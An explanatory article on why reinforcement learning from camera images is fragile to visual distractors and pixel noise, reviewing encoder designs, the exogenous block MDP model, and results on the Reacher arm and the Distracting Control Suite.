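# Why pixel-based reinforcement learning is fragile to distractors and input noise, and which representation choices reduce that fragility

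## Learning to act from camera images, and what can spoil the images

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. When the program's only input is camera images, this is called reinforcement learning from pixels. The approach appeals to roboticists because cameras are cheap and work in places where nobody can fit a sensor to every object of interest. But a program that has learned to perform a task well against a plain background can fail when a ball rolls through the picture or the image turns grainy, even though the task hasn't changed. Much of the research on this fragility concerns the representation, the short list of numbers that a neural network extracts from the image and that the program uses to choose its actions.

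### The arm and its learning problem

Many of the experiments use Reacher, a simulated arm with two links and two joints. The arm moves in a plane, and its tip must reach a target. At each time step the program receives an observation (here an image, or a few successive ones) and outputs an action, which is a torque for each joint. The simulator moves the arm and returns a reward, which in the simplest version is 1 if the tip is close to the target and 0 otherwise. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. One attempt is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return.

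Reward often comes late. A torque applied now may bring the tip into the target thirty steps later, with zero reward in between. Reinforcement learning handles this delay with a value function, which estimates the future return if the policy continues from the current situation. A Q-function estimates the same return given a particular next action, so it can be used to rank the available torques.

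In *State Representation Learning from Demonstration*, Merckling, Coninx and colleagues (2019) describe the true state of their Reacher arm with four numbers: two joint angles and two angular velocities. Their policy receives two successive colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. Four numbers are enough to describe the state because the target stays in place throughout a training run. If the target moved to a new place for each episode, the policy would also need its two coordinates, making six numbers, which is still far fewer than an image contains.

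This disparity causes problems, but a learner can also exploit it. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) states the goal that the amount of experience a learner needs should grow with the size of the small hidden state, not the size of the image. Reaching that goal depends on the encoder, the network that turns images into the representation.

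### How SAC trains an encoder

Most of the experiments rest on soft actor-critic, or SAC, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe in full. SAC trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a Q-function. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness. The policy maximises the expected sum of

r + α · H(π),

where r is the reward, H(π) is the entropy of the policy (how spread out its choice of action is) and α sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus keeps the arm trying different torques for longer.

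SAC stores every step it experiences in a memory, the replay buffer, as an observation o, an action a, a reward r and the next observation o′. Training draws old steps from the buffer again and again, which saves experience. For each step the critic's estimate Q(φ(o), a), with φ as the encoder, should match a target

y = r + γ · [Q̄(φ̄(o′), a′) − α log π(a′ | o′)].

Here a′ is an action sampled from the current policy at o′, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target from changing abruptly. The critic's error is the squared difference between its estimate and y. Training then moves the actor towards a distribution in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), so actions with higher estimated value become more likely.

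For image input, the encoder usually consists of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses an encoder that reduces three stacked colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers, to a vector of 50. The actor and critic share the convolutional layers, but only the critic's error updates them. If the actor's updates also reached the shared layers, each one would shift the Q-values that the actor is trained to match. Yarats and colleagues found that blocking those updates improved results considerably. In principle, blocking them loses little, since SAC derives its policy from the Q-function anyway.

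The encoder's only training signal is one number per stored step, the error of a value estimate. Training shifts each filter in the direction that would have reduced that error. The loss has no term for joints, targets or balls. This is end-to-end reinforcement learning from pixels in the strict sense, because the encoder and policy learn together from reward alone.

### Distractors and input noise

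A distractor is anything visible that changes but affects neither the reward nor the part of the world that matters for the task. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) use videos behind the robot, drifting colours and a moving camera as distractors. They add the condition that the learner can neither control the distractions nor request more of them for practice. Efroni and colleagues give the everyday example of someone with a camera walking on a path beside a pond, where the camera also records ducks, ripples and swaying trees.

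Input noise is random change of pixel values, drawn afresh at each time step, like the grain of a cheap sensor in poor light.

Distractors and noise behave differently over time. A ball near the left edge of the picture will still be near the left edge in the next frame, so a model trained to predict images can reduce its error by tracking the ball. The grain in one frame carries no information about the grain in the next. Averaging n frames of a motionless arm therefore shrinks independent noise by a factor of √n (and blurs the arm if it moves), while averaging frames with a moving ball only smears the ball. A network can in principle learn what the ball looks like and ignore it, but if noise is heavy enough to hide the arm, no encoder can recover the lost information from that frame.

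Where the noise falls also matters. Merckling and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the camera image, including the arm. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, add Gaussian noise only to the background and draw the robot's pixels over it. Although both add Gaussian noise to images, a result for one may not carry over to the other.

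### The exogenous block MDP

Efroni and colleagues introduced a formal model for such situations, and *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) still builds on it. The starting point is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In a *block* MDP the state is out of sight and the learner receives an image instead, with the guarantee that no image can arise from two different hidden states. An *exogenous* block MDP further splits the hidden state into a task part s, here the arm and its target, and an irrelevant part ξ, here the ball or the video. The two parts start independently and move independently:

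p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ).

The arm's next position depends on its current position and the torques, and the ball's next position depends only on the ball. The image depends on both. In Luo and colleagues' version, the reward R(s, a) depends only on the task part and the action, so ξ cannot affect it.

The factor p(ξ′ | ξ) can describe different kinds of disturbance. For a looping video of N frames, Luo and colleagues let ξ be the frame number, which goes up by one at each step and returns to zero at the end. For noise drawn independently at each step, ξ′ does not depend on ξ. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead includes such noise in the process that renders the image, and keeps ξ for disturbances with their own dynamics.

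The split reduces the number of situations a learner has to explore. Suppose a coarse description distinguishes 100 arm states and 1,000 ball positions. A learner that treats every combination as a separate situation has 100,000 to explore, while one that has found the split has only the 100 arm states.

The reward in Reacher depends on the target, so the target is relevant to the task even though the arm's torques do not move it. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for control with visual distractors, accordingly lists the goal's location with the joint positions and velocities in the task part, and the camera viewpoint, background and robot colour in the irrelevant part. A criterion based only on what the actions can change would instead group the target with the ball.

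### Where the model breaks down

The model does not hold if a ball can knock the arm aside, which makes s′ depend on ξ, or if a bystander steps back when the arm swings, which makes ξ′ depend on s. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) notes that ruling out all interaction is stricter than an earlier definition by Dietterich and colleagues.

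The guarantee that an image reveals the hidden state fails more easily. Even a single clean frame of Reacher does not meet it, because a still picture does not show velocity. *LS3* (2021), a robot-control method tested on a modified Reacher, gives this as the reason for stacking several frames, and Yarats and colleagues stack three for the same reason. With stacked frames as the observation, the guarantee holds again for a clean camera.

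Occlusion also breaks the guarantee that each image can come from only one arm position. While the ball covers the tip of the arm, several arm positions produce the same picture. Strong noise over the whole image has a similar effect. Gaussian noise on the arm's own pixels violates the guarantee at any strength, because it gives every pattern of pixels some probability under every arm position, but when the noise is weak, the chance of confusing two positions is too small to matter. Once that chance is no longer small, the problem is partially observable, and the policy needs a history of images. The frames from before the ball covered the arm, together with the torques applied since then, are enough to work out roughly where the arm must be. Two or three stacked frames are a very short history, and if an occlusion outlasts them, the policy has to guess the arm's position.

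### What a good representation keeps and drops

Where the model does hold, there exists an ideal encoder φ*, which maps each observation to its task part s and to nothing else. Luo and colleagues use it to define perfect denoising. Take an observation o, a second one o₊ with the same task part but a different disturbance, and a third one o₋ with a different task part. An encoder φ denoises perfectly if, for every such triple,

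φ(o) = φ(o₊) ≠ φ(o₋).

On Reacher, this means that the representation must stay exactly the same when the ball moves and must change when the arm moves. The second requirement matters as much as the first, because an encoder that outputs the same vector for every image is immune to distractors but useless for choosing actions.

Efroni and colleagues use "under-abstraction" for keeping too much information, such as a separate internal state for each arrangement of ducks, and "over-abstraction" for merging situations that call for different actions. *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes how over-abstraction can arise in a walking robot. If the reward depends only on the robot's centre of mass, a representation that serves only to predict reward can discard the joint angles and velocities, which are needed to choose the right torques.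 Reacher with its 0-or-1 reward is an even starker case, because the immediate reward depends only on whether the tip is in the target.

### Two failures

A policy trained with a disturbance present can fail to learn, even if it is tested with the same kind of disturbance. A policy can also learn well on clean images but perform poorly when a disturbance first appears after training. Both failures produce a low test score in a cluttered scene, but the learning curve distinguishes them because it stays low in the first case and climbs in the second. Merckling and colleagues test for the first failure, since their noise and ball are present from the beginning. Stone and colleagues test for both in separate experiments, one that adds distractions after training on clean images and one that includes them from the start.

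A mixed case lies between the two. *Seen* distractors come from the same collection in training and testing, while *unseen* ones appear only in testing. Stone and colleagues train with up to 60 background videos and can then test on either those or 30 others. If a study reports only a low score on unseen videos, readers can't tell whether the policy failed to cope with any moving backgrounds or coped only with the ones it knew. Luo and colleagues criticise most earlier work for reporting only results on unseen videos and so confusing robustness with generalisation.

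If the photograph behind the arm never changes during training, it is not a distractor in the sense used here. The encoder can rely on it as safely as on a blank wall, and the photograph can do harm only if someone replaces it with a different one.

### Versions of Reacher and their scores

"Reacher" names several simulated arms with the same two joints and different rules, and their scores are not interchangeable.

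Merckling and colleagues adapted their version of Reacher from OpenAI's Gym collection to the physics simulator PyBullet. They report the probability that the arm gets from a random starting position to the goal within 50 steps. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) includes another version among its benchmark tasks. It places the target at random and has an easy form with a large target and a hard form with a small one. The reward is 1 for each step the tip spends inside the target, so returns over a 1,000-step episode run from 0 to 1,000. The Farama Foundation's *Reacher*, in the Gymnasium collection that succeeded Gym, gives a penalty that grows with the distance to the target.

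| Version | Episode | Reward at each step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyBullet Reacher (Merckling and colleagues) | up to 50 steps | 1 near the goal, otherwise 0 | success rate, 0 to 1 |
| Control Suite Reacher, easy and hard (Tassa and colleagues) | 1,000 steps | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | return, 0 to 1,000 |
| Gymnasium Reacher (Farama Foundation) | 50 steps | minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty on the action | negative return, better when closer to 0 |

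A success rate of 0.9 and a return of 900 measure different things. The success rate counts the episodes in which the arm reaches the target in time, regardless of when it arrives within the limit. The return counts the steps the arm spends in the target. An arm that always arrives at step 500 and stays there scores 500, and an arm that arrives immediately in half of its episodes and never in the rest also averages 500. A perfect 1,000 is usually impossible because the arm needs time to reach the target. *dm_control* (2020), the later description of the Control Suite, treats scores below 800 as clearly sub-optimal. In the runs of Yarats and colleagues, SAC averaged 953 on the easy task when it received the true state. When it received clean images showing only the arm and its target, it averaged 121.

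## A two-joint arm, a moving ball and a noisy camera

Engineers can often build a good robot controller in a laboratory, where motion capture reports the robot's exact position, but then need the robot to work where it has only a camera. Merckling and colleagues give drones as an example in the first version of their paper. The laboratory controller can't fly the drone outdoors without motion capture, but it can still provide demonstrations of the right action in different situations. Merckling and colleagues use such demonstrations to train an image encoder. They test the encoder on Reacher with a ball moving through the picture and noise on every pixel, and compare it with SAC trained on the same pictures by reward alone.

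### Sixteen controllers and one encoder

The later version of the paper uses the PyBullet Reacher. In the hard condition, Merckling and colleagues add both the pixel noise and a ball that starts at a random place with a random velocity. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, which is about 4% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 255, as they usually do. Noise at that level is visible as grain but is far too weak to hide the arm.

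Training starts without images. SAC learns a reaching policy from the true joint angles and velocities and the target's coordinates, which is an easy problem. Fixing the target in 16 different places turns this policy into 16 "oracles", each of which reaches one place well. Every oracle produces 238 training paths from various starting positions, and another 60 for validation. For each step, Merckling and colleagues store the previous image o₁, the current image o₂ and the oracle's torques a. At up to 50 steps per path, this gives at most 190,400 training examples.

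The next stage trains a network to choose the same torques from the images. An encoder φ, made of three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, turns each image into either 8 or 24 numbers. The representation joins the results for the two images,

s = [φ(o₁), φ(o₂)],

so it has 16 or 48 numbers, and a comparison of its two halves reveals how fast the arm is moving. Sixteen small networks, called heads, then predict torques from s, one head for each oracle. Head ψₖ learns by reducing the average of

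‖ψₖ(s) − a‖²

over the examples from oracle k. Each head has its own weights, but the errors of all 16 heads shape the one encoder.

An encoder trained on a single reaching movement could drop any part of the arm's state that the movement doesn't require. Training on many targets makes this less likely. Merckling and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem without images, in which a network tracks a projectile from its coordinates. Going from one oracle to six cut the tracking error from 0.0315 to 0.0171. Eight oracles did no better (0.0184), and results varied a lot between runs.

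Finally, the heads are discarded and the encoder's weights are frozen. SAC then trains a new policy for a new, randomly placed target. The policy takes s as input and learns only from the reward.

Encoding the ball doesn't improve the predictions under this scheme, because the oracles received no information about the ball and their torques depend only on the arm. Pixel noise doesn't help predict the torques either, and a network that reacts to it will predict worse, assuming there are too many examples to memorise. The encoder therefore learns from the demonstrations what to ignore, without anyone having to label the ball.

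### Compressing the picture instead

Merckling and colleagues compare their encoder with two others that learn from the same demonstration images but don't use the torques. Those two are designed to compress each image so that as much of it as possible can be reconstructed.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, treats an image as a point in a space with 12,288 dimensions. It subtracts the average image ō and finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. With the first 24 directions as the columns of a matrix W, the code for an image o is

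z = Wᵀ(o − ō),

and ō + Wz is the redrawn image. No other linear method gets a smaller average squared error out of 24 numbers.

An autoencoder replaces these matrix products with neural networks. One network compresses the image into a short code, another reconstructs the image from the code, and training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction. Merckling and colleagues use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which also adds randomness to the code during training and penalises codes that are far from a standard normal distribution.

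Neither method takes into account which parts of the image matter for the task. A moving object contributes to the squared error according to how many pixels it changes and how strongly, so the ball competes with the arm for space in the code. The arm has only two joint angles, but its image is not a linear function of them. As a link rotates, pixels switch on in one place and off in another, so PCA needs many directions to draw the link in every position. The same is true of the ball. Eight numbers per image are too few to keep everything, and the tip of the arm may well be lost. Botteghi, Alaa and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Robotics Priors in Continuous Action Spaces*, describe this as a known weakness of autoencoders, which tend to ignore small objects even when the task depends on them.

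Two further baselines have the same layers as φ. The random fixed encoder keeps its random initial weights throughout. In the raw-pixel learner, SAC trains the layers together with the policy from reward alone.

### What the disturbance cost each encoder

The table gives the success rate as a mean and standard deviation over eight runs, each with its own random target.

| Input to SAC | Size | Clean images | Noise and ball |
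|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-trained encoder | 48 | 0.992 ± 0.008 | 0.928 ± 0.029 |
| Demonstration-trained encoder | 16 | 0.980 ± 0.022 | 0.833 ± 0.082 |
| PCA | 48 | 0.908 ± 0.072 | 0.725 ± 0.10 |
| PCA | 16 | 0.832 ± 0.13 | 0.591 ± 0.18 |
| Variational autoencoder | 48 | 0.749 ± 0.27 | 0.650 ± 0.13 |
| Variational autoencoder | 16 | 0.574 ± 0.16 | 0.448 ± 0.18 |
| Random fixed encoder | 48 | 0.552 ± 0.21 | 0.143 ± 0.14 |
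| Random fixed encoder | 16 | 0.239 ± 0.13 | 0.086 ± 0.037 |
| Raw pixels, end to end | 48 | 0.365 ± 0.39 | 0.106 ± 0.063 |
| Raw pixels, end to end | 16 | 0.118 ± 0.13 | 0.149 ± 0.14 |
| True state | 4 | 0.995 ± 0.005 | 0.995 ± 0.005 |

The demonstration-trained encoder loses little performance under the disturbance and stays well ahead of the others. With 48 numbers, its lead over PCA in the hard condition is 0.203, more than five times the standard error of that difference (the uncertainty that remains after averaging eight runs per method). PCA's lead over the VAE is much less certain. PCA is ahead in all four comparisons, but its lead exceeds two standard errors only with 16 numbers on clean images.

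Narrowing the code hurts the compression methods, PCA and the VAE, more than the demonstration-trained encoder. On clean images, shrinking the representation from 48 numbers to 16 lowers performance by 0.012 for the demonstration-trained encoder, 0.076 for PCA and 0.175 for the VAE. In the hard condition, the drops are 0.095, 0.134 and 0.202. Merckling and colleagues also suppose that noise and a ball make the narrow code dramatically worse for compression, but their results don't support this. The drop grew by 0.058 for PCA and 0.027 for the VAE, compared with 0.083 for the demonstration-trained encoder. This comparison is a little unfair to the demonstration-trained encoder, which was so close to perfect on clean images that shrinking the code made almost no difference there.

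In the first version of the paper, from September 2019, Merckling and colleagues got a similar result with the Control Suite Reacher, grey images and DDPG, an older actor-critic algorithm than SAC. With noise and a ball, the arm learned only with the demonstration-trained encoder or PCA, and at small sizes the demonstration-trained encoder was clearly better. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on one simulator or learning algorithm. Results for autoencoders were less consistent, since the autoencoder failed in 2019 but a variational autoencoder reached 0.650 in the later version.

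In the 2019 experiment, success rose as the representation grew to 48 numbers, but was lower at 128 and zero at 4,096, the number of pixels in the grey image.

It is still unclear why a linear method should beat a neural network at this. The suggestion in 2019 was that autoencoders encode mostly the background and lose the arm, while PCA, being linear, can't discard the arm completely. A different suggestion, in the later version, is that the variables most useful for control are those that change from one step to the next, which may not be the directions in which images vary most. That is a good argument against compression in general, but it applies to PCA at least as much as to the VAE.

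### The pixel learner was already failing

The raw-pixel rows are rather weak evidence that end-to-end learning is fragile. With 48 numbers, success drops from 0.365 to 0.106 when the noise and ball are added. The clean runs have a standard deviation of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of them must have come close to solving the task while others learned next to nothing. The drop is less than two standard errors. With 16 numbers, success rises from 0.118 to 0.149, a difference that could easily be chance.

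On clean images the raw-pixel learner even scores below the random encoder, 0.365 against 0.552 at the larger size and 0.118 against 0.239 at the smaller. Neither gap is conclusive by itself, but both favor the random encoder, which is odd because training would normally improve an encoder. One plausible reason is that the random encoder never changes, so SAC can learn a policy from its outputs, however poor they are. Each update to a trainable encoder changes what its outputs mean to the rest of the network. Merckling and colleagues did not test this explanation.

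Whatever the cause, a learner that fails on clean images has a problem before any distractor is added, and that problem has a known remedy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) altered the training images of SAC from pixels, chiefly by random cropping or shifting. On the clean, easy Reacher of the Control Suite, this raised its score after 500,000 steps from 145 to 955. The raw-pixel learner in Merckling and colleagues' table was trained without such augmentation. With it, the learner might have scored near 0.9 on clean images, and adding the ball might then have lowered that score a lot or hardly at all.

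The random encoder gives better evidence that the disturbance does harm. When it outputs 48 numbers, its success falls from 0.552 to 0.143, a drop of more than four standard errors. Its weights never change, so the noise and ball can't have spoiled its training. They contaminate its output, and SAC's actor and critic, which learn only from reward, don't learn to ignore the contamination. Part of the difficulty therefore lies in learning a policy from a cluttered representation.

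### Noise or ball?

Merckling and colleagues always add the noise and the ball together, so nobody can read off from the table which of them does the damage. For PCA, a short calculation points to the ball. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the clean images, whose eigenvectors are the directions that PCA finds. Independent noise with variance σ² in every pixel changes this matrix to

Σ + σ²I,

where I is the identity matrix. Adding a multiple of I leaves the eigenvectors as they were. With enough images, then, and apart from some clipping at pure black and white, noise doesn't alter what PCA keeps. It only adds a jitter with standard deviation σ = 10 to each number in the code. An arm movement that changes 200 pixel values by 100 each shifts the image by 100 × √200 ≈ 1,400 in the same units, so the jitter should be negligible for the leading directions. A moving ball, by contrast, does change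 Σ and takes up directions that the arm could have used.

The calculation doesn't apply to neural networks, which can respond nonlinearly to grain. The paper has no runs with only the noise or only the ball, which would have separated their effects for every method in the table. The experiment also doesn't test unseen distractors. The ball's path varies, but the same kind of ball appears from pretraining through testing, so an encoder that has learned to ignore it might still fail when a hand or a flickering lamp appears.

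### How much the expert data explains

PCA and the VAE trained on the same demonstration images, so the demonstration-trained encoder's lead over them must come from the torques, or from training to predict torques instead of reconstructing pixels. Its lead over the raw-pixel learner has more possible causes. The encoder had up to 190,400 examples labeled with expert torques, while the raw-pixel learner received no reward until it reached the target by chance. The comparison also omits the experience SAC needed to produce the oracles.

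The later paper *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods that use the true state during training but don't need it afterward. The first trains a teacher with SAC on the true state, then trains a student that sees only images. The student acts, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reaches, and the student learns to reduce the squared difference between the two actions, the same loss used for Merckling and colleagues' heads. The second method is a form of SAC whose critic receives the true state during training while its actor sees only images.

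Across 16 tasks with three runs each, imitation did clearly better than reinforcement learning from images on hard tasks, and similarly or slightly worse on easy ones, where SAC with the true state converges within 4 million steps. Reinforcement learning from images did slightly better on most of the five Control Suite tasks. Mu and colleagues suspect that noisy learning signals during exploration limit the image network's performance on the hard tasks.

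Reaching with a two-joint arm is surely one of the easier tasks, so a good part of the gap between 0.992 and 0.365 on clean images probably comes from access to the true state during training rather than from imitation itself. The result is weaker evidence about the hard condition, because Mu and colleagues used standard images without added distractors. A critic that is given the true state can't confuse the ball with the arm, but its actor still has to find the arm in the picture. It is an open question whether the actor would do so as reliably as an encoder trained on demonstrations.

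### Encoders trained without demonstrations

Demonstrations require someone to solve related tasks first. An older approach uses general knowledge about how physical things move. Lesort, Seurin and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors*, tested it on a simulated Baxter robot that reaches for a button, with an encoder that reduces each image to three numbers. The encoder learns from four "robotic priors", which Jonschkowski and Brock had proposed in 2015:

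- the representation should change little from one step to the next;
- the same action should always change it by a similar amount;
- in similar states, the same action should also change it in a similar direction;
- if the same action earns different rewards in two states, their representations should lie apart.

Lesort and colleagues scored each encoder by taking the images with the most similar representations and measuring the mean squared distance between the robot's true hand positions in them, so lower scores are better. With two cubes and a lever moving around the scene, an encoder trained with the priors scored 0.079, an autoencoder scored 0.099, and an encoder trained directly on the true hand position scored 0.030.

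The ranking flipped when the distractor was the robot's other arm, which stayed still during each recording but changed position between recordings. The priors then scored 0.28 and the autoencoder 0.148. The encoder trained with the priors had put each of the 26 recordings into a separate cluster. A still object satisfies the prior that favours slow change, and none of the four priors brings representations from different recordings closer together. The formulas for the last two contain a factor exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two representations, so pushing recordings apart can reduce the loss. Lesort and colleagues fixed this with a fifth prior, which requires images taken at one known reference position to have the same representation. That lowered the score to 0.078, close to the 0.071 of the encoder trained on true positions, but someone has to identify when the arm is at the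 reference position. The fifth prior also wasn't enough when every object changed colour between recordings (0.196 against 0.040). Lesort and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these encoders, so the effect on reaching is unknown.

Merckling, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Exploratory State Representation Learning*, replace the demonstrations with exploration. Their method, XSRL, computes the next representation from the current image o, the current representation s and the action a,

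s′ = φ(o, s, a),

and a second network must draw the *next* image from s′. Because s′ is ready before the next image arrives, it can't contain anything about that image which was impossible to predict. Feeding s back in also gives the encoder a memory, which two stacked frames lack. To collect varied experience without any reward from a task, an exploring policy seeks out transitions from which a further network fails to guess the action, and transitions where the encoder is still changing.

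In a maze where one wall took a random colour at every step, the network drew that wall in neutral grey, because the average of many random colours is grey and predicting the average minimises squared error. With the encoder frozen, SAC then learned to navigate as well as it did without the changing colours. It reached the goal in 98% of attempts, the same as with the true state. In the ordinary maze, it reached the goal in 34% of attempts with an autoencoder, even with well-chosen exploration data, and in 27% with a random encoder. XSRL had no clear advantage over the autoencoder on a simulated running robot. With scores scaled so that the true state gives 1, XSRL reached 0.82 and the autoencoder 0.87, a difference within the spread of the runs.

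None of the three environments was Reacher, and the wall is more like pixel noise than like the ball, because its colour is chosen at random at each step. XSRL drops it because it is unpredictable, not because it is irrelevant. The same filter would remove a coloured signal light that the robot is supposed to obey, as the paper acknowledges. A rolling ball poses the opposite problem because its next position is easy to predict from its recent ones, so a network that has to generate the next image benefits from tracking it.

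## Moving backgrounds, colours and cameras: the Distracting Control Suite

Merckling and colleagues' raw-pixel learner did not work on clean images. A better test of what distractors do starts with a learner that does, then adds one disturbance at a time at controlled strengths. Stone and colleagues at Google built the Distracting Control Suite for this purpose. It adds camera movement, colour changes and video backgrounds to six Control Suite tasks without changing their physics.

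The six simulated robot tasks are catching a ball in a cup, swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning a hinged body with a finger, running on two legs as a "cheetah", walking, and the easy version of Reacher.

### How the suite alters the picture

Two angles, a distance and a roll angle describe the camera's position. A camera scale β between 0 and 1 limits how far these can differ from their original values. Each angle can change by up to 90° × β, and the distance can range from 1 − 0.5β to 1 + 1.5β times the original. At β = 0.2, each angle can change by up to 18°, and the camera can be between 0.9 and 1.3 times its original distance away. It stays aimed at the robot or at the robot's starting position.

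The colour scale is the largest change allowed in each object's red, green and blue values, which range from 0 to 1.

Stone and colleagues take the background videos from DAVIS 2017, a public collection of short clips. In Reacher, the floor becomes fully transparent, so the video is visible all around the arm and its target. In the running and walking tasks, the floor stays opaque because it needs to be visible for these tasks.

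All three distractions have a static and a dynamic form. In the static form, the suite samples a camera position, a set of colours and a single video frame at the start of each episode and keeps them fixed. In the dynamic form, the camera drifts with a randomly changing velocity, the colours change in small random steps, and the video plays forwards and backwards without cuts.

The policy sees only part of this smooth motion, because it repeats each action for several simulator steps before receiving a new image. It repeats each action four times in Reacher and eight times in the pole task. Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2022) point out in *Domain invariant Q-learning for model-free robust continuous control under visual distractions* that eight repeats make the background and the camera jump by eight frames between successive images, which breaks the continuity and makes an otherwise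 easy task hard.

### Random cropping

Stone and colleagues test SAC and QT-Opt, an algorithm first used for robot grasping. QT-Opt learns a Q-function but has no actor network, so it chooses an action by sampling many candidates, keeping those with the highest estimated value and sampling again near them. They run each algorithm with and without random cropping, which had made learning from clean images work a year earlier.

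In RAD, Laskin and colleagues' method, the simulator renders 100 × 100 pixel frames, and the learner trains on a random 84 × 84 window, chosen from 17 × 17 = 289 possible positions. All the frames in a stack share one window, because different windows would make a motionless arm appear to move.

DrQ, which Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, developed at the same time, starts with an image of 84 by 84 pixels. It adds a border of 4 pixels by repeating the pixels at the edge, then cuts out a random window of the original size. The picture thus shifts by up to 4 pixels in each direction. DrQ also averages over several shifts. If f(o′, νₖ) is the next observation shifted by a random amount νₖ, the critic's target (leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness) is

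y = r + γ · (1/K) · Σₖ Q̄(f(o′, νₖ), a′ₖ),

where K is 2 and a′ₖ is the action the policy chooses for that shifted image. DrQ also averages the critic's error over two shifts of the current observation. All this averaging makes the training signal less noisy. With one shift instead of two, DrQ is essentially RAD.

Cropping was originally used to counter overfitting. Kostrikov and colleagues found that SAC without cropping did worse as its image encoder grew, but when they added cropping, encoders with 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters performed about equally well.

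Cropping seems to help mostly by steadying the early stage of learning, rather than by teaching the encoder to recognise the robot wherever it appears in the picture. The clean Control Suite never requires that ability, because its cameras don't move relative to the robot. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes a cheetah run in which cropping stopped after 500,000 steps, and the score afterwards rose slightly, if anything.

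Random crops may still help somewhat against distractors. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained robot policies on demonstrations and found that random crops helped with unfamiliar objects and table textures as well as new camera positions.

Stone and colleagues confirm that cropping greatly improves performance on clean images. After 500,000 steps on easy Reacher, plain SAC scores 188 and SAC with RAD's cropping scores 962. QT-Opt scores 306 without cropping and 969 with it. With cropping, both learners score high enough that distractions could lower their performance substantially.

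### Distractions that appear only after training

In the first experiment, Stone and colleagues train on clean images, test with one kind of distraction at a time, and average the scores over the six tasks. The best methods lose half their score at a camera scale of 0.2, a colour scale of 0.6 or a background blend below 0.1.

The blend is the weight of the video when the suite mixes it with the plain background. At 0.1, each background pixel is 90% original and 10% video, so its value can't change by more than about 26 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person would see a faint image of a street or a park behind a clear robot. The colour scale of 0.6, by contrast, allows drastic changes to the robot's colours.

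Static distractions, such as a still photograph behind the robot, do about as much harm in this experiment as dynamic ones, such as a moving video. This suggests that the policies fail because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because something in it moves.

### Distractions present from the start

Training with the same distractions helps with backgrounds, where the policies trained without distractions were weakest, and to a lesser extent with camera positions. It makes hardly any difference with colours. Scores still fall as the distractions get stronger, even though the learner has trained with them.

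Dynamic distractions are now better for the learner than static ones, at least for cameras and backgrounds. Stone and colleagues suggest that this is because they provide more variety, which is plausible given that a run of 500,000 steps contains 500 episodes. A static run therefore shows the learner 500 camera positions or background frames, while a dynamic run on Reacher can show a different one in each of its 125,000 images.

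Stone and colleagues also vary the number of background videos used in training. As the number grows, the score on those videos falls, while the score on the 30 unseen videos rises at first and then levels off. More videos alone therefore don't produce a policy that ignores the background. The length of training stays the same, so the learner sees less of each video, which may explain some of the decline on the training videos.

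The levelling-off may be due more to these learners than to the videos. In *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models*, Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues (2021) trained CoRe, a system with a memory that learns to predict how its representation will change. When they increased the number of training videos from 2 to 60, its scores on unseen videos rose on all six tasks. On Reacher, the score rose from 610 to 843. That increase is uncertain on its own, with standard errors of 96 and 83, but improvement on all six tasks is hard to attribute to chance.

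### Reacher with all three distractions

The benchmark proper applies all three distractions at once, in training and in testing. The easy level sets the camera and colour scales to 0.1 and uses 4 videos. The medium level sets the scales to 0.2 and uses 8 videos. The suite's code also contains a hard level, for which Stone and colleagues report no scores. The table follows easy Reacher through the two reported levels, with the mean return over five runs after 500,000 steps. ("Easy" in the name of the task has nothing to do with the distractions.)

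| Learner | Clean | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 188 | 82 | 99 | 75 | 103 |
| SAC + RAD | 962 | 102 | 173 | 93 | 93 |
| SAC + DrQ | 968 | 113 | 221 | 82 | 101 |
| QT-Opt | 306 | 132 | 137 | 109 | 117 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 969 | 181 | 428 | 94 | 105 |
| QT-Opt + DrQ | 974 | 171 | 343 | 112 | 108 |

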